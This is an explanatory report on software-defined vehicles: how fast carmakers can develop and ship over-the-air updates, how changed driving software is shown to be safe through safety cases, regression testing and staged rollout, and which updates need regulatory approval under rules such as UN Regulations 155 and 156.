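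A cheaper fallback system may only be able to stop the car in its lane, where a better one could reach the next exit. *Fail operational strategies* (Schorn, 2021) describes fail-operational design as always a trade-off between economic limits and the amount of redundancy and diversity. A driverless taxi that works most of the day can spread the cost of a capable fallback over far more hours than a private car can, and it has no driver to rely on when the fallback reaches its limits.

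## How centralised designs aim to ship features in weeks

A carmaker has to install backup sensors and computers at the factory, but it can keep changing the software that uses them. Supporters of centralised designs therefore expect new features to reach drivers far sooner. In *Autoware to Demystify the Software-Defined Autonomous Mobility*, Kutuk writes that a carmaker takes six to seven years to release a new feature in a vehicle line, but could take "months, maybe weeks" if engineers developed and tested it in the cloud and sent it to cars automatically.

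### What "weeks" could measure

"Weeks" could mean the time a team needs to write a feature, the time from first idea to passed tests, the interval between releases, or the time an update takes to reach every car. Outsiders can observe the interval between releases most easily, but it is a poor guide to how long any single feature took. On average,

features in development = features released per week × weeks spent on each feature

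A carmaker that releases one feature every four weeks while working on 26 at once therefore spends two years on each.

Kutuk's six to seven years is about as long as it takes to develop a whole vehicle. McKinsey's *Winning the automotive software development race* gives 40 to 50 months for established carmakers, from the start of a project to the release of its software. Newer companies design and develop an entire car in 24 to 30 months. Comparing the midpoints of these ranges, 27 months is 40% shorter than 45, but it is still more than two years. A cycle of weeks is conceivable only for a feature that runs on a car the company has already built.

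### Where the months go

According to McKinsey, an established carmaker may need more than a year and a half after fixing its requirements to produce the first version in which all the software runs together. The final release can take another one to four years.

| Step | What takes the time | What a central computer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Agreeing what the feature does and what else it affects | Little, although data from cars on the road can settle some questions |
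| Hardware | Choosing, ordering and testing chips and sensors | Nothing, unless the car already has what the feature needs |
| Supplier software | Contracts, change requests and separate release dates | A lot, if the carmaker owns the code |
| Integration | Making separately written programs work together | A lot, if engineers combine them every day |
| Validation | Tests in simulation, on benches and on roads | Part of it, because physical tests take as long as before |
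| Approval | Showing that the change is acceptable | Little |
| Rollout | Getting the software into every car | Little, if the older car already has a modem and a suitable gateway |

A centralised layout helps most directly with integration, because a few computers with shared operating systems replace dozens that each have their own. The time saved on supplier software depends more on contracts than on the layout.

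### Programs that do not depend on one chip

Engineers have to rewrite a program for each new chip if the program relies on circuits specific to the old one. A hardware abstraction layer avoids this by giving programs a standard set of commands, such as "set the front left brake to 30 bar", and translating them for whatever chip and valve the car has. Advanced Propulsion Centre UK's *Software Defined Vehicle Value Chains* calls this layer the key mechanism for separating software from hardware. When the carmaker changes chips, it adapts the layer and leaves the programs above it unchanged, though it still has to measure their timing again on the new chip.

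Service interfaces let programs use one another's functions. If the seats and the charging system offer their functions as services, a programmer can make the driver's seat recline during fast charging without asking the seat supplier for new code. The seat program must still reject such a request when the car is moving. Advanced Propulsion Centre UK warns that this style of software makes integration and whole-system tests more important, particularly where functions of different criticality share a computer.

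Containers let engineers run the same packaged program on a cloud server and in a car. In 2021, the processor designer Arm announced a project called SOAFEE to adapt such cloud methods to vehicles. Its first worked example, the Open AD Kit, packages the open-source driving software Autoware in containers. Kutuk calls the approach "cloud-native" and acknowledges that phones and cloud services do not face the same safety requirements as cars. A cloud server has different memory and runs different programs alongside the package, so a test there cannot show whether a brake request will arrive on time in the car.

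### Testing without a car

Continuous integration helps engineers find mistakes earlier. Each time a programmer submits a change, servers combine it with everyone else's work, build the whole system, run automated tests and reject the change if it fails. On the older schedule, two teams might misunderstand each other in the second month and find out only when their programs first run together, more than a year later.

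Engineers need a way to run the tests long before there is a car. A virtual ECU is a program that imitates a control unit well enough to run its real software on an ordinary computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control unit to a simulator that feeds it artificial sensor signals and reads its commands.

A carmaker with 20,000 one-minute test scenarios would need two weeks to run them all on one hardware bench operating day and night, or almost three days on five benches. With 500 rented virtual copies, the full set would take 40 minutes, so engineers could run it several times a day and save the benches for scenarios that need real hardware. The virtual copies can catch a wrong formula, but engineers need a bench to detect output that arrives too late or a chip that overheats. They need a real car to check whether the simulator models tyre grip on ice correctly.

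A test bench at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) narrows the last of these gaps. Engineers remove a car's wheels and bolt the car to machines that load its axles, so that it can brake, accelerate and corner in place while a digital copy of it drives through a simulated scenario (Schmitz, 2025). They can also replay real accidents involving automated vehicles.

Suppliers report large time savings, but not nearly enough to cut development from years to weeks. Elektrobit told Girling, Burnett and Lampinen (2025), in *Software-Defined Vehicle Magazine*, that one maker of central computers had used its virtual ECU tool to reduce time to market by 30 to 35% and costs by 25 to 40%. Elektrobit sells the tool and did not name the customer. With the same saving, a 45-month project would still take about 30 months. Arm claims that its ready-made set of processor designs lets teams start on software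 before the chip exists and brings new models to market at least a year sooner. That figure, too, is for whole cars.

### Equipment that waits for its software

A software update cannot add a radar, so a carmaker has to install the hardware for later features in advance and leave it partly unused. If this hardware costs €300 per car and one owner in five eventually buys the feature, each owner who buys it has to pay €1,500 to cover the hardware in all five cars.

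Buyers may also resent paying for parts they already own. Girling and colleagues recall the swift backlash when BMW charged a subscription for heated seats. An automotive partner at the consultancy Roland Berger told them that customers want new features but do not really want to pay for them after a free trial. This weakens the business case for dormant hardware.

### One feature from idea to car

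Advanced Propulsion Centre UK describes an update that changes how electric cars manage energy in cold weather. Data from cars on the road show that the software heats the battery more than it needs to. Engineers write a rule that heats it less and prepare an update package for cars with one type of battery in cold regions. Each car downloads the package in the background and checks that it suits the car's hardware and current state. The car writes the new software to inactive memory while the old version keeps running, then switches to the new version at night. If the new version fails, the car returns to the old one. The carmaker then monitors energy use and battery temperature.

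The next table adds invented but plausible durations, in weeks, for this feature in two kinds of car. The older car cannot receive updates remotely, so it gets the feature at its yearly workshop visit, which is on average half a year away.

| Step | Several suppliers' ECUs, no remote updates | Central computer, carmaker's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 6 | 4 |
| Writing the software | 20 | 3 |
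| Integration | 12 | 2 |
| Validation | 16 | 10 |
| Approval | 4 | 4 |
| Rollout | 26 | 4 |
| Total | 84 | 27 |

The feature arrives about six months after the first data analysis, instead of nineteen. Programming takes three weeks of that time. Hardware does not appear in the table because the heater is already in the car. If the feature needed a second temperature sensor, only new cars could have it.

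### How often driving software changes

Rivian, a US maker of electric pickups and SUVs, builds its vehicles around a few central and zonal computers and updates their software often. RivianTrackr's *Vehicle Updates*, a list kept by a Rivian owner who runs a news site about the company, summarises ten releases from version 2024.43 to 2025.34. If the second number is a calendar week, as its range and spacing suggest, the releases were about five weeks apart.

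| Change to driving | Releases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New or extended driver-assistance function | 4 | The driver can adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the system off |
| Adjustment or fix to steering, ride or driver assistance | 5 | Better steering in two driving modes |
| None listed | 1 | A redesigned energy app and faster charging |

All ten releases also changed media, navigation, charging or other conveniences. So Rivian regularly changes its driving software, but more often to adjust it than to add a function. None of the summaries mentions the friction brakes, although they are so short that they could have left out a small change. An update can also affect braking without changing the brake unit. Rivian Roamer, a site that tracks updates on cars that owners register with it, lists a release that changed the perception software behind Rivian's active safety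 features.

Version numbers may also indicate how long a release takes to prepare. Rivian Roamer's *Rivian Software Update 2026.07* (2026) reports that the first cars received that release on 9 April. If the number refers to the seventh week of the year, Rivian spent about eight weeks on it. This was a light release, and the changes previewed in RivianTrackr's *What's Coming In Rivian Software 2026.07* are mostly to music streaming and connectivity.

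#### Two years of hands-free driving

Larger driver-assistance improvements came much more slowly. Release 2025.06 brought an enhanced motorway assistant to Rivian's second-generation cars, and 2025.34 extended it to more urban and suburban highways. On 18 December 2025, Rivian began releasing Universal Hands-Free, which steers, accelerates and brakes on 3.5 million miles of marked roads in the US and Canada. According to the release notes on Rivian Roamer, it does not stop at traffic lights, make turns or react to crossing vehicles, and drivers should not use it on wet roads.

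In November 2026 Rivian opened a test programme for the next big step, assisted driving along a whole route. The Daily Car News' *Rivian opens Autonomy Early Access Program to R2 and Gen 2 R1* (2026) reports that owners have to live in California or Florida, pay for the company's driver-assistance subscription and pass a review of their driving. The programme opened eleven months after the first release of Universal Hands-Free. Release dates do not show when work on either feature began, so the full development times were probably longer.

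All of these features also rely on an attentive driver as the fallback, so Rivian's record is weak evidence of how quickly anyone could update a car that drives unsupervised.

#### From the first car to the last

Within two days, Rivian had offered the December release to 54% of the 4,181 cars tracked by Rivian Roamer, and within six days to 76%. A release in May 2026, mainly for the voice assistant, reached 77% of 5,705 tracked cars in its first week. Cars without Rivian's connectivity subscription mostly had to wait until the second week, and Rivian Roamer recorded a few first offers as late as October. Owners who register with a tracking site are probably keener on updates than most.

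NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) covers a correction to Rivian's hands-free motorway software. Owner notification began in October 2025, and by 21 January 2026, 24,107 of the 24,214 affected cars (99.6%) had the remedy. Six months later, 64 cars were still without it. It is therefore fair to say that an update takes weeks to reach nearly all of a connected fleet, though a safety correction may reach cars faster than an optional feature.

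Other carmakers are moving to fewer, larger releases, according to Motor1's *Automakers Are Quietly Halting Weekly OTA Updates*. Ford, for example, now sends them in predictable batches. Motor1 attributes the slower pace to cost, safety rules and owners' fatigue with constant changes. Carmakers also commonly send a release to a small group of cars first and check for problems before continuing, so owners of the same model may get a feature weeks apart.

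More updates do not necessarily mean better cars. In a J.D. Power survey reported by Dealership Guy (2026), 40% of owners had received an update. Of those, 27% said it improved their car and 58% noticed no difference, so only about one in nine of all owners surveyed reported an improvement from an update. Some who noticed no difference may still have benefited, because many updates fix faults that a given driver never encountered.

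### What carmakers have delivered by late 2026

The new computers and their common software must exist before anyone can add features to them quickly. The next table separates what companies have delivered from what they still plan.

| Programme | Delivered by late 2026 | Still planned |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen and Rivian | Rivian R2, on sale since June 2026 | First Volkswagen in 2027, main platform in 2029 |
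| Volkswagen and Xpeng | Five electric models in China | Hybrid and petrol cars from 2027 |
| Ford FNV4 | Nothing; Ford cancelled it | None |
| Stellantis and Applied Intuition | Infotainment software, by the companies' account | Shared software for body functions and driver assistance |
| TRATON and Applied Intuition | No trucks for customers | New trucks from 2028 |
| Applied EV | Six generations of a cabinless utility vehicle | Driverless work for customers, from the third quarter of 2026 at the earliest |
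| CeCaS | A test bench and research results | Cars from 2033 |

#### Volkswagen's two architectures

In 2021, Volkswagen announced a common platform for its Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche electric cars, which it aimed to launch in 2026. Problems at Cariad, its software subsidiary, delayed the project, and Volkswagen's finance chief now says the platform will launch in 2029 and reach large volumes in 2030 (Castillo, 2026, *Volkswagen SSP Will Run on Rivian Software Starting in 2029*). The platform's software will come from a joint venture with Rivian, in which Volkswagen has agreed to invest up to $5.8 billion. The first Volkswagen to use the joint venture's architecture is a €20,000 car due in 2027. In October 2026, the companies announced that the architecture's zonal controllers will use NXP microcontrollers (EconoTimes, 2026, *Volkswagen Selects NXP Chips for Rivian Venture's Vehicle Architecture*).

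Volkswagen's Chinese architecture, developed with the carmaker Xpeng, is already in use, and *CEA架构要“反向输出”欧洲* (刘, 2026) lists five Volkswagen models that had it in 2026. Reuters' *Volkswagen considers using Chinese software for Europe, report says* (2026) repeated a claim by *Manager Magazin* that it might also go into about three quarters of the next Volkswagen, Skoda and Cupra models in Europe. 刘 cites estimates that this would save €4 to 5 billion in development, or about €3 billion after subtracting Volkswagen's continuing share of the joint venture's fixed costs. The finance chief replied that the regional split "hasn't changed", but that Volkswagen was considering using parts of the Chinese platform in parts of Europe.

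The Chinese cars show that a large, old carmaker can get a new architecture into production, but the number of models isn't evidence that it can then release feature updates in weeks.

#### Ford, Volvo and the cost of starting again

Ford designed FNV4 to replace separate ECUs with zones under a central computer, and to end its dependence on many suppliers. It cancelled the project in 2025 because of rising costs, delays and the difficulty of combining software from hundreds of suppliers, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report cited by Girling and colleagues. Ford lost $5 billion on software and electric vehicles together in 2024, so the cost of FNV4 alone is unclear. A central computer gives a carmaker more control over integration, but the carmaker must be able to do that work itself. Ford is trying again with its next electric platform.

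Volvo has finished its software-defined car, and the first EX60 for a customer left the factory in April 2026. Its technology chief describes five years of work on the car in Computer Weekly's *How Volvo built software for a two and a half tonne moving object*. The International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* describes the transition as "neither quick nor cheap" and mentions Tesla, which moved to a centralised design in 2017. Long delays are therefore not inevitable, but a company that promises features in weeks may first need five years or more to build the platform.

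#### Borrowing a platform instead

Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, is using software from Applied Intuition, a Silicon Valley company. Applied Intuition's *Inside the Vehicle OS Partnership Powering Stellantis's AI-Defined Future* (2026) reports that the two companies finished an infotainment system in under two years instead of four. In the same announcement, Stellantis' technology chief gives the usual time as three or four years, so the saving may be closer to a third than a half. This is the most concrete time saving reported for any of these programmes, but the figure comes from the companies themselves and covers only infotainment. The extension to driver assistance and body functions, announced in May 2026, is only planned.

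*The TRATON GROUP and Applied Intuition Announce TRATON ONE OS* (2026) describes the common software platform of Applied Intuition and TRATON, the truck maker that owns Scania and MAN. The companies had already worked together for more than a year, and they planned the first hardware tests for April 2026 and new trucks for 2028. That schedule allows about three years from the start of work to the first truck, even though the platform builds on a software company's existing product.

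Applied EV makes a central controller that handles motion, power and steering for vehicles without a driver's cabin. NXP, which supplies its chips, wrote that the first driverless vehicles would start work for customers in the third quarter of 2026 at the earliest. NXP says the design makes updates easier but gives no development times. It also counts more than 100 of its own chips in Applied EV's electronics and vehicle, so the design still leaves plenty of hardware to buy and test.

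CeCaS, a German research project led by the chip maker Infineon, had more than 30 partners and more than €88 million in funding over three years. Schmitz writes that its central computer is intended for cars built from 2033. The project may well produce better tools before then, but it is not evidence of how fast carmakers can release features today.

#### Selling the car before the software is finished

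Remote updates can let a carmaker launch a car sooner without shortening development, because some features can be delivered after launch. When Rivian introduced the R2, the first update left out the voice assistant, the mobile hotspot, the garage-door opener and a set of security features, which were to follow later, according to RivianTrackr's *2026.20*. Delaying a garage-door opener is a minor inconvenience to customers, but a carmaker cannot leave brake software until after launch.

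### Cars that outlast their computers

*Providing Security Updates to Automobile Software* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an average age of 12.6 years for vehicles on US roads. Phone makers support their products for six to eight years, and people keep a phone for only 2.8 years on average. Arm's processor platforms take about five years to reach road-ready vehicles, so the processor design in a car of average age could be more than seventeen years old.

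Rivian's first-generation cars already miss some new features. The December 2025 release gave them a customisable driver display and various fixes, but not Universal Hands-Free. A carmaker can limit new features to those its oldest computer can run, or maintain different software for each generation. If it introduces new hardware every three years and supports cars for fifteen, it has five generations to test before each release. The two weeks of bench tests in the earlier example would become ten weeks on the same bench.

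Advanced Propulsion Centre UK finds that established carmakers are adding zonal parts to existing designs instead of replacing them, because the old designs have proven reliable and there are known ways to test them. Their software therefore has to work with both old and new parts from the start. Even if releases are fast at first, they may slow down as the fleet ages, unless the carmaker automates its tests or stops adding features to older cars.

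### When writing code is no longer the slow part

Language models are greatly reducing the time it takes to write code. Schmitz reports that TUM researchers in the CeCaS project used them to turn written specifications into vehicle code within seconds. The specifications had to be complete and free of contradictions, which AI can help to check. Engineers can write such a specification for a seat or a battery heater, but not for recognising a pedestrian.

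If AI reduced the writing time in the battery example from three weeks to zero, the total would fall from 27 weeks to 24. Instant integration would bring it to 22, of which validation, approval and rollout would still take 18.

AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners, aims for AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks in the long term and to reduce errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%. Fraunhofer IESE (2026), the software-engineering institute responsible for much of the project's safety work, presents these as goals. "Support" could mean anything from drafting a test to completing the whole task. The total number of errors could also rise if teams write more functions. Twice as many functions with 30% fewer errors in each would contain 40% more errors overall.

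Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at the institute, sees little point in much faster development if the safety case then lags behind by months. The institute is studying how AI could trace what a change affects and keep the safety argument up to date. AI can also generate tests, and simulators can run millions of them at low cost. This should shorten validation considerably for faults that a simulator can reproduce.

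Faults that appear only on real roads take driving time to find. If a new version of a driving feature makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours of driving to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A hundred test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take a month to reach that total, however quickly engineers wrote the code. A mistake ten times rarer would take most of a year. If 24,000 customers each used the feature for an hour a day, they would reach 30,000 hours in less than two days. But customers would then encounter the fault first, which is a good reason to start with a small group of drivers who have passed a review, as Rivian did with its newest feature.

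## How changed software is shown to be safe and approved

A carmaker that releases driving software every few weeks cannot repeat years of testing each time. It must determine which existing evidence still applies to the new version and produce new evidence where the old no longer applies. In many countries it also needs an authority's approval for some of the changes.

### What a safety case contains

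Engineers organise their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim might be that a car does not hit stationary obstacles in its lane on dry motorways below 130 km/h. Supporting claims might be that the sensors detect such obstacles, that a brake command arrives within a set time and that the brakes can then stop the car. Each supporting claim needs its own test results, calculation or proof.

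The UK requires safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, for nuclear power plants. Jackson and colleagues compare this method to the way engineers assess a new skyscraper. Nobody can test beforehand whether the tower will collapse, so engineers analyze the forces it must withstand. They concede that safety cases lack the scientific basis of statistical testing, because a case is only as strong as experts find its argument convincing.

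A safety case is useful for software updates because it links each piece of evidence to a particular claim. The table applies this to the higher limit on regenerative braking from an earlier example and to a newly trained network for recognising objects.

| Evidence | Regenerative limit rises from 40 to 60 kW | New training for the perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the brake hardware | Still valid | Still valid |
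| Stopping distance on ice | Repeat | Still valid |
| Delay from camera to brakes | Repeat for units with new code | Check again, since more detections mean more work for later programs |
| Share of pedestrians detected | Still valid | Repeat in full |
| Crash record from earlier driving | Mostly valid if only braking changes | In doubt |

### Impact analysis and regression testing

Engineers fill in such a table by impact analysis. They start from the changed part, follow its outputs to every other part that uses them, and list the safety claims that depend on any of those parts. This works only if their record of the connections is complete, and the BMW interviews and the slowdowns caused by shared memory suggest it is often incomplete.

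Regression testing can catch some of what the analysis misses. Engineers repeat the old tests on the new version to check whether anything that used to work has broken. If the new version passes 10,000 randomly chosen scenarios without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about three in 10,000 scenarios of the same kind. The result provides little evidence about situations that the scenarios leave out.

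A new version can also score better overall while failing in cases the old one handled. Suppose the old network detected 9,900 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one detects 9,930. The new network may have detected 70 that the old one missed but failed to detect 40 that the old one found. If most of those 40 are children, the car has become more dangerous near schools despite its better score. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case.

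### Why a retrained network is harder to contain

If a programmer edits the rule that lowers a car's speed in fog, the new code never runs in clear weather. Engineers can read the code to confirm that it calculates the same speed in clear weather as before, although they may still have to check the timing.

Retraining a neural network changes the numbers, called weights, that it uses for every input. For example, a toy detector multiplies an object's height in metres by one weight and its speed in metres per second by another, adds the results, and reports a person if the total is at least 1. Both weights start at 0.5. The detector misses someone in a wheelchair, so developers retrain it, and the weights become 0.4 for height and 0.8 for speed.

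| Person | Height | Speed | Old total | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user crossing the road | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 (missed) | 1.04 (detected) |
| Adult stepping slowly off the kerb | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 (detected) | 0.96 (missed) |

The developers fixed one error and caused another in a case they had not considered. The reason is easy to see with two weights, but a real network may have millions, and most of them can influence any given result.

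Proof tools do not solve this yet. Jackson and colleagues name the size of the neural networks and their non-linear units as obstacles. A common type of unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive one unchanged, so a proof has to consider both cases. A hundred such units can produce up to 2^100 combinations of cases.

Developers can limit the effects of retraining through the network's design. If lane detection and pedestrian detection have separate final layers, retraining only the pedestrian layers leaves lane detection unchanged. An end-to-end model has fewer parts that can be retrained without affecting the others.

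### 275 million miles without a death

Miles driven on public roads seem to avoid these difficulties, because they test the whole car at once. However, fatal crashes are so rare that the distances become enormous. If human drivers cause f deaths per mile, a car that is exactly as dangerous has a chance of about e^(−fn) of driving n miles without one. For that chance to fall to 5%,

n = −ln(0.05)/f ≈ 3.00/f

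Jackson and colleagues cite the research organisation RAND's figure of 275 million miles for the required test distance, which corresponds to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's driverless taxis have come close to the lower figure. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June. If one version of the software had driven all of them without a death, the confidence would be just under 95%.

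But Waymo's total mileage covers many software versions. If ten versions had each driven 27 million miles, a version as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 75% chance of driving its 27 million miles without a death. The national death rate also includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities.

According to Jackson and colleagues, any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Under this rule, a carmaker that updates its software often could never finish collecting the evidence. For example, a fleet driving five million miles a week would need 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, and with a release every five weeks it would use eleven versions in that time.

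Less severe crashes give an answer sooner because they happen more often. Waymo found that its vehicles had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers had one such crash per million miles and a new version had 82% fewer, ten million miles would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that the new version has a lower injury crash rate, which the same fleet would drive in two weeks. This would not prove that the version causes fewer deaths, since it might handle city traffic well and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

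Near misses are even more frequent. A European Commission study, summarised by the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, tested such warning signs on US recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could reveal a worse software version early, but they do not directly measure its death rate.

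### When earlier miles still count

Jackson and colleagues' rule is too strict for a change that engineers can confine to certain situations. Suppose an update affects only driving through roadworks, which make up 1% of a car's miles. The new death rate is then

0.99 × (rate elsewhere) + 0.01 × (rate in roadworks)

Suppose roadworks make up 1% of driving and were as dangerous per mile as the rest before the update. If the update made them ten times as dangerous, the overall rate would rise by 9%. The miles driven before the update remain good evidence for the other 99% of driving, so engineers can concentrate new tests on roadworks. They still have to make sure that the danger there hasn't risen much more than tenfold.

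The argument depends on proof that behaviour elsewhere has not changed. For the edited fog rule, engineers can prove this by reading the code and measuring the timing. For a retrained network, they can only replay recordings and look for differences, and the recordings may not contain the rare situation in which the new version fails. When a network has been substantially retrained, it seems best to treat mileage from before the change as evidence that the company develops software well, and only as weak evidence about the new version.

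A small checker can preserve more of the safety evidence when other software changes. If the checker alone ensures that the car never hits a stationary obstacle in its lane, the evidence for that property remains valid after any retraining that leaves the checker and the rest of its trusted base unchanged. This evidence does not cover errors outside the checker's task, such as a needless stop or a wrong turn.

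### Contracts between components

In a modular safety case, each component has its own safety argument, and the argument for the whole car uses only the guarantees each component provides to the others. Engineers can then replace a component without rewriting the whole argument, provided the new one meets the same guarantees.

In *Automatisierung des Managements zukünftiger (Funktions-) Updates*, Möstl, Schlatow and colleagues describe how a car could check part of this by itself. Every component comes with a contract listing its assumptions about the platform and what it guarantees if they hold. When an update arrives, a program called the Multi-Change Controller generates possible configurations and runs admission tests on them. Only a configuration that passes every test can be used.

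One such test could apply the timing bound from the motorway example, in which the planner's worst-case response time was 60 milliseconds and the whole chain took at most 317. If the limit for the chain is 350 milliseconds, a new planner that takes up to 80 passes with a total of 337, but one that takes up to 95 brings the total to 352 and fails, even if it plans better routes.

The contract is useful only if the program keeps to it. Möstl and colleagues therefore run components in separate memory areas on a microkernel and use monitors to limit resources such as processor time and network access. They chose cruise control, steering feedback and stability control as applications for two research vehicles, one of them full size with four separately driven wheels. If the new control units behave unexpectedly, a central gateway can switch them off so that older, proven controllers run the vehicle.

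Writing the contracts is difficult even for these functions. Control engineers specify how well a car should follow a command, and someone has to translate that into limits on delay and variation. If the limits are too strict, the carmaker pays for unnecessary computing power. Contracts for perception are harder to write. Möstl and colleagues find it less clear what a monitor should measure in a chain of programs that process sensor data. A contract can guarantee that a network produces a result within 40 milliseconds, but nobody knows how to write a complete contract for recognising pedestrians.

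### Shadow mode, staged rollout and rollback

In shadow mode, new driving software runs in customers' cars on live sensor data, but its commands do not reach the actuators. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the active software or the driver. In the earlier example, 24,000 customers' cars took less than two days to drive the 30,000 hours likely to reveal a mistake that happens once in 10,000 hours. With shadow mode, engineers can test new software over those hours without the mistake affecting the driving.

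If the new version would have changed lanes but the car stayed in its lane, the shadow-mode recording does not show how other drivers would have reacted to the lane change. If both versions overlook the same object, their decisions may match and nobody notices the error. The extra software also needs processor time and memory, so engineers must keep it from slowing the version that is driving.

In a staged rollout, the new version controls only a small group of cars at first. The main benefit is limiting the harm done before the carmaker discovers a problem. The next table assumes the same fleet and the same mistake, and that the carmaker needs three days to stop the update after the mistake first occurs.

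| Cars with the new version | Expected further mistakes in three days | Time to reach 30,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (1%) | 0.07 | 125 days |
| 2,400 (10%) | 0.7 | 12.5 days |
| 24,000 (all) | 7 | 1.25 days |

Releasing changed software to a very small group of vehicles is safe, but it takes months to reveal a rare fault. Enlarging the group in steps is a reasonable compromise. Running the software in shadow mode first removes the more frequent faults, which shortens the first step.

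Rollback returns a car to its previous software. If a function runs on several computers, they must all be rolled back together to avoid an untested mix of versions. Rollback can also bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed. It does not help during an emergency on the road, when the fallback system or the driver has to stop the car first.

Monitoring continues after the last car has the update. Monitors in the car can record programs that run late, blocked commands and emergency stops, and the carmaker can compare how often these events occur under the new and old versions. A sudden increase during the rollout is a reason to stop it, even if nobody has crashed.

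### Two European projects that are still at the planning stage

Nitsche and colleagues lead UP2DATE4SDV, a project that began in 2025 and aims to let carmakers update software, replace hardware and move programs between computers without losing the evidence that the car is safe. Before an update, a digital copy of the car would check whether the new combination of programs has enough processor time and memory. The car would then run its own safety and security checks, and monitors would track the program's use of resources afterwards.

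One planned demonstrator connects simulated traffic to a board with small computers. The partners intend to update parts of Autoware on it and to swap one computer for a more powerful model while the others keep working. A later demonstrator will use automotive chips on a hardware-in-the-loop test bench. The partners also plan to have outside certification bodies assess the method. Their paper contains no measurements, so it does not yet show that the checks catch unsafe updates or save time.

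Mod2SDV is more recent and focuses on the safety case. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2 December 2026) describes it as just launched. The project's partners want to automate impact analysis, so that a computer can show which evidence remains valid after a change and which tests engineers have to repeat. They plan to do this by linking hazards, safety requirements and evidence to a model of the car's design. Test benches in different places would connect real components to simulated ones.

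Mod2SDV has no results yet. Its approach could save a lot of work on changes with clear boundaries, such as a new braking limit. It will probably save less work on retrained networks, because a model of the car's design can show which programs use a network's output but not which pedestrians the network will now miss.

### Which updates need approval before release

Under type approval, an authority certifies a vehicle type before the maker may sell it. The EU, the UK and Japan use this system, while the United States lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. The table applies the main rules to three updates.

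| Update | Countries using UN Regulation 156 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| New music app | No approval; the carmaker keeps a record | Filing with the industry ministry | No approval |
| Higher regenerative-braking limit | Extended or new approval if compliance may be affected | Filing with test evidence | No approval; the car must still meet federal standards |
| Retrained network for Level 3 driving | Extended or new approval if compliance may be affected | Ministry approval | No federal approval |
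| Who classifies the update | The carmaker, subject to audits | The carmaker, subject to the ministry's review | The carmaker |

#### UN Regulations 155 and 156

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Both require the vehicle maker to have a management system (documented processes and responsibilities) as well as approval of the vehicle type. In the UK, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the agency examines these systems through audits and interviews. Only a vehicle maker can obtain approval under Regulation 155, but it must also show that it manages the risks from its suppliers. Security patches go through the same process as any other update.

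The EU began phasing in these rules in July 2022. Regulation 155 has applied to existing types of ordinary production cars since July 2024. Regulation 156 has applied since 7 July 2026 to all new complete vehicles whose makers use software to change approved characteristics after registration.

According to Glama's copy of *UN Regulation No. 156*, a carmaker must be able to identify every software version in an approved system and find the other systems that depend on that system. The certificate for the carmaker's update management lasts up to three years, and its expiry alone does not invalidate existing vehicle approvals. The authority can check the carmaker at any time and can withdraw the certificate.

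India's rules for update management divide the decisions in the same way. The *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024) from ICAT, an Indian test agency, says that the carmaker assesses and documents whether an update affects any approved system, directly or indirectly. If there is no effect, as with many bug fixes, the carmaker can release the update without contacting the authority. If the update may affect compliance, the carmaker must first apply for an extension or a new certification.

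The word "may" sets a low threshold. A retrained driving network could behave differently in almost any situation, so a cautious carmaker would often have to apply. But the carmaker has a commercial reason to decide that nothing relevant has changed, and an auditor who examines its processes will not see every decision.

Regulation 156 makes it easier to trace these decisions through the Rx software identification number (RXSWIN), where x is the number of another regulation. For example, UN Regulation 79 covers steering, so R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for a car's steering approval. The RXSWIN changes when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. An inspector can compare it with the carmaker's records to find out which software versions should be in the car.

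Regulators are still adapting this system to cars already on the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, under the newer version of the rules, a carmaker that updates registered cars needs a software number for each approval it assesses, unless it plans no software updates for that system. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would add software numbers to the regulations on braking, steering and driver assistance. It would also let a carmaker seek separate approvals for the software in new and registered cars, and extend an approval after production of the model ends.

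ISO 24089 is the international standard for software update engineering. The Vehicle Certification Agency calls it the closest match to Regulation 156, and carmakers can use it to support their case in an audit. It describes how to plan and carry out updates but does not authorize anyone to approve them.

#### Driver assistance and automated driving

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible, and it has its own requirements for software identification and for extending an approval after a change. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

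The first worldwide rules for automated driving are nearly in place. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported their adoption on 24 June. The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which other countries can write into their own law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still calls it a draft and gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that the global technical regulation has no effect in a country until that country adopts it through its own procedure.

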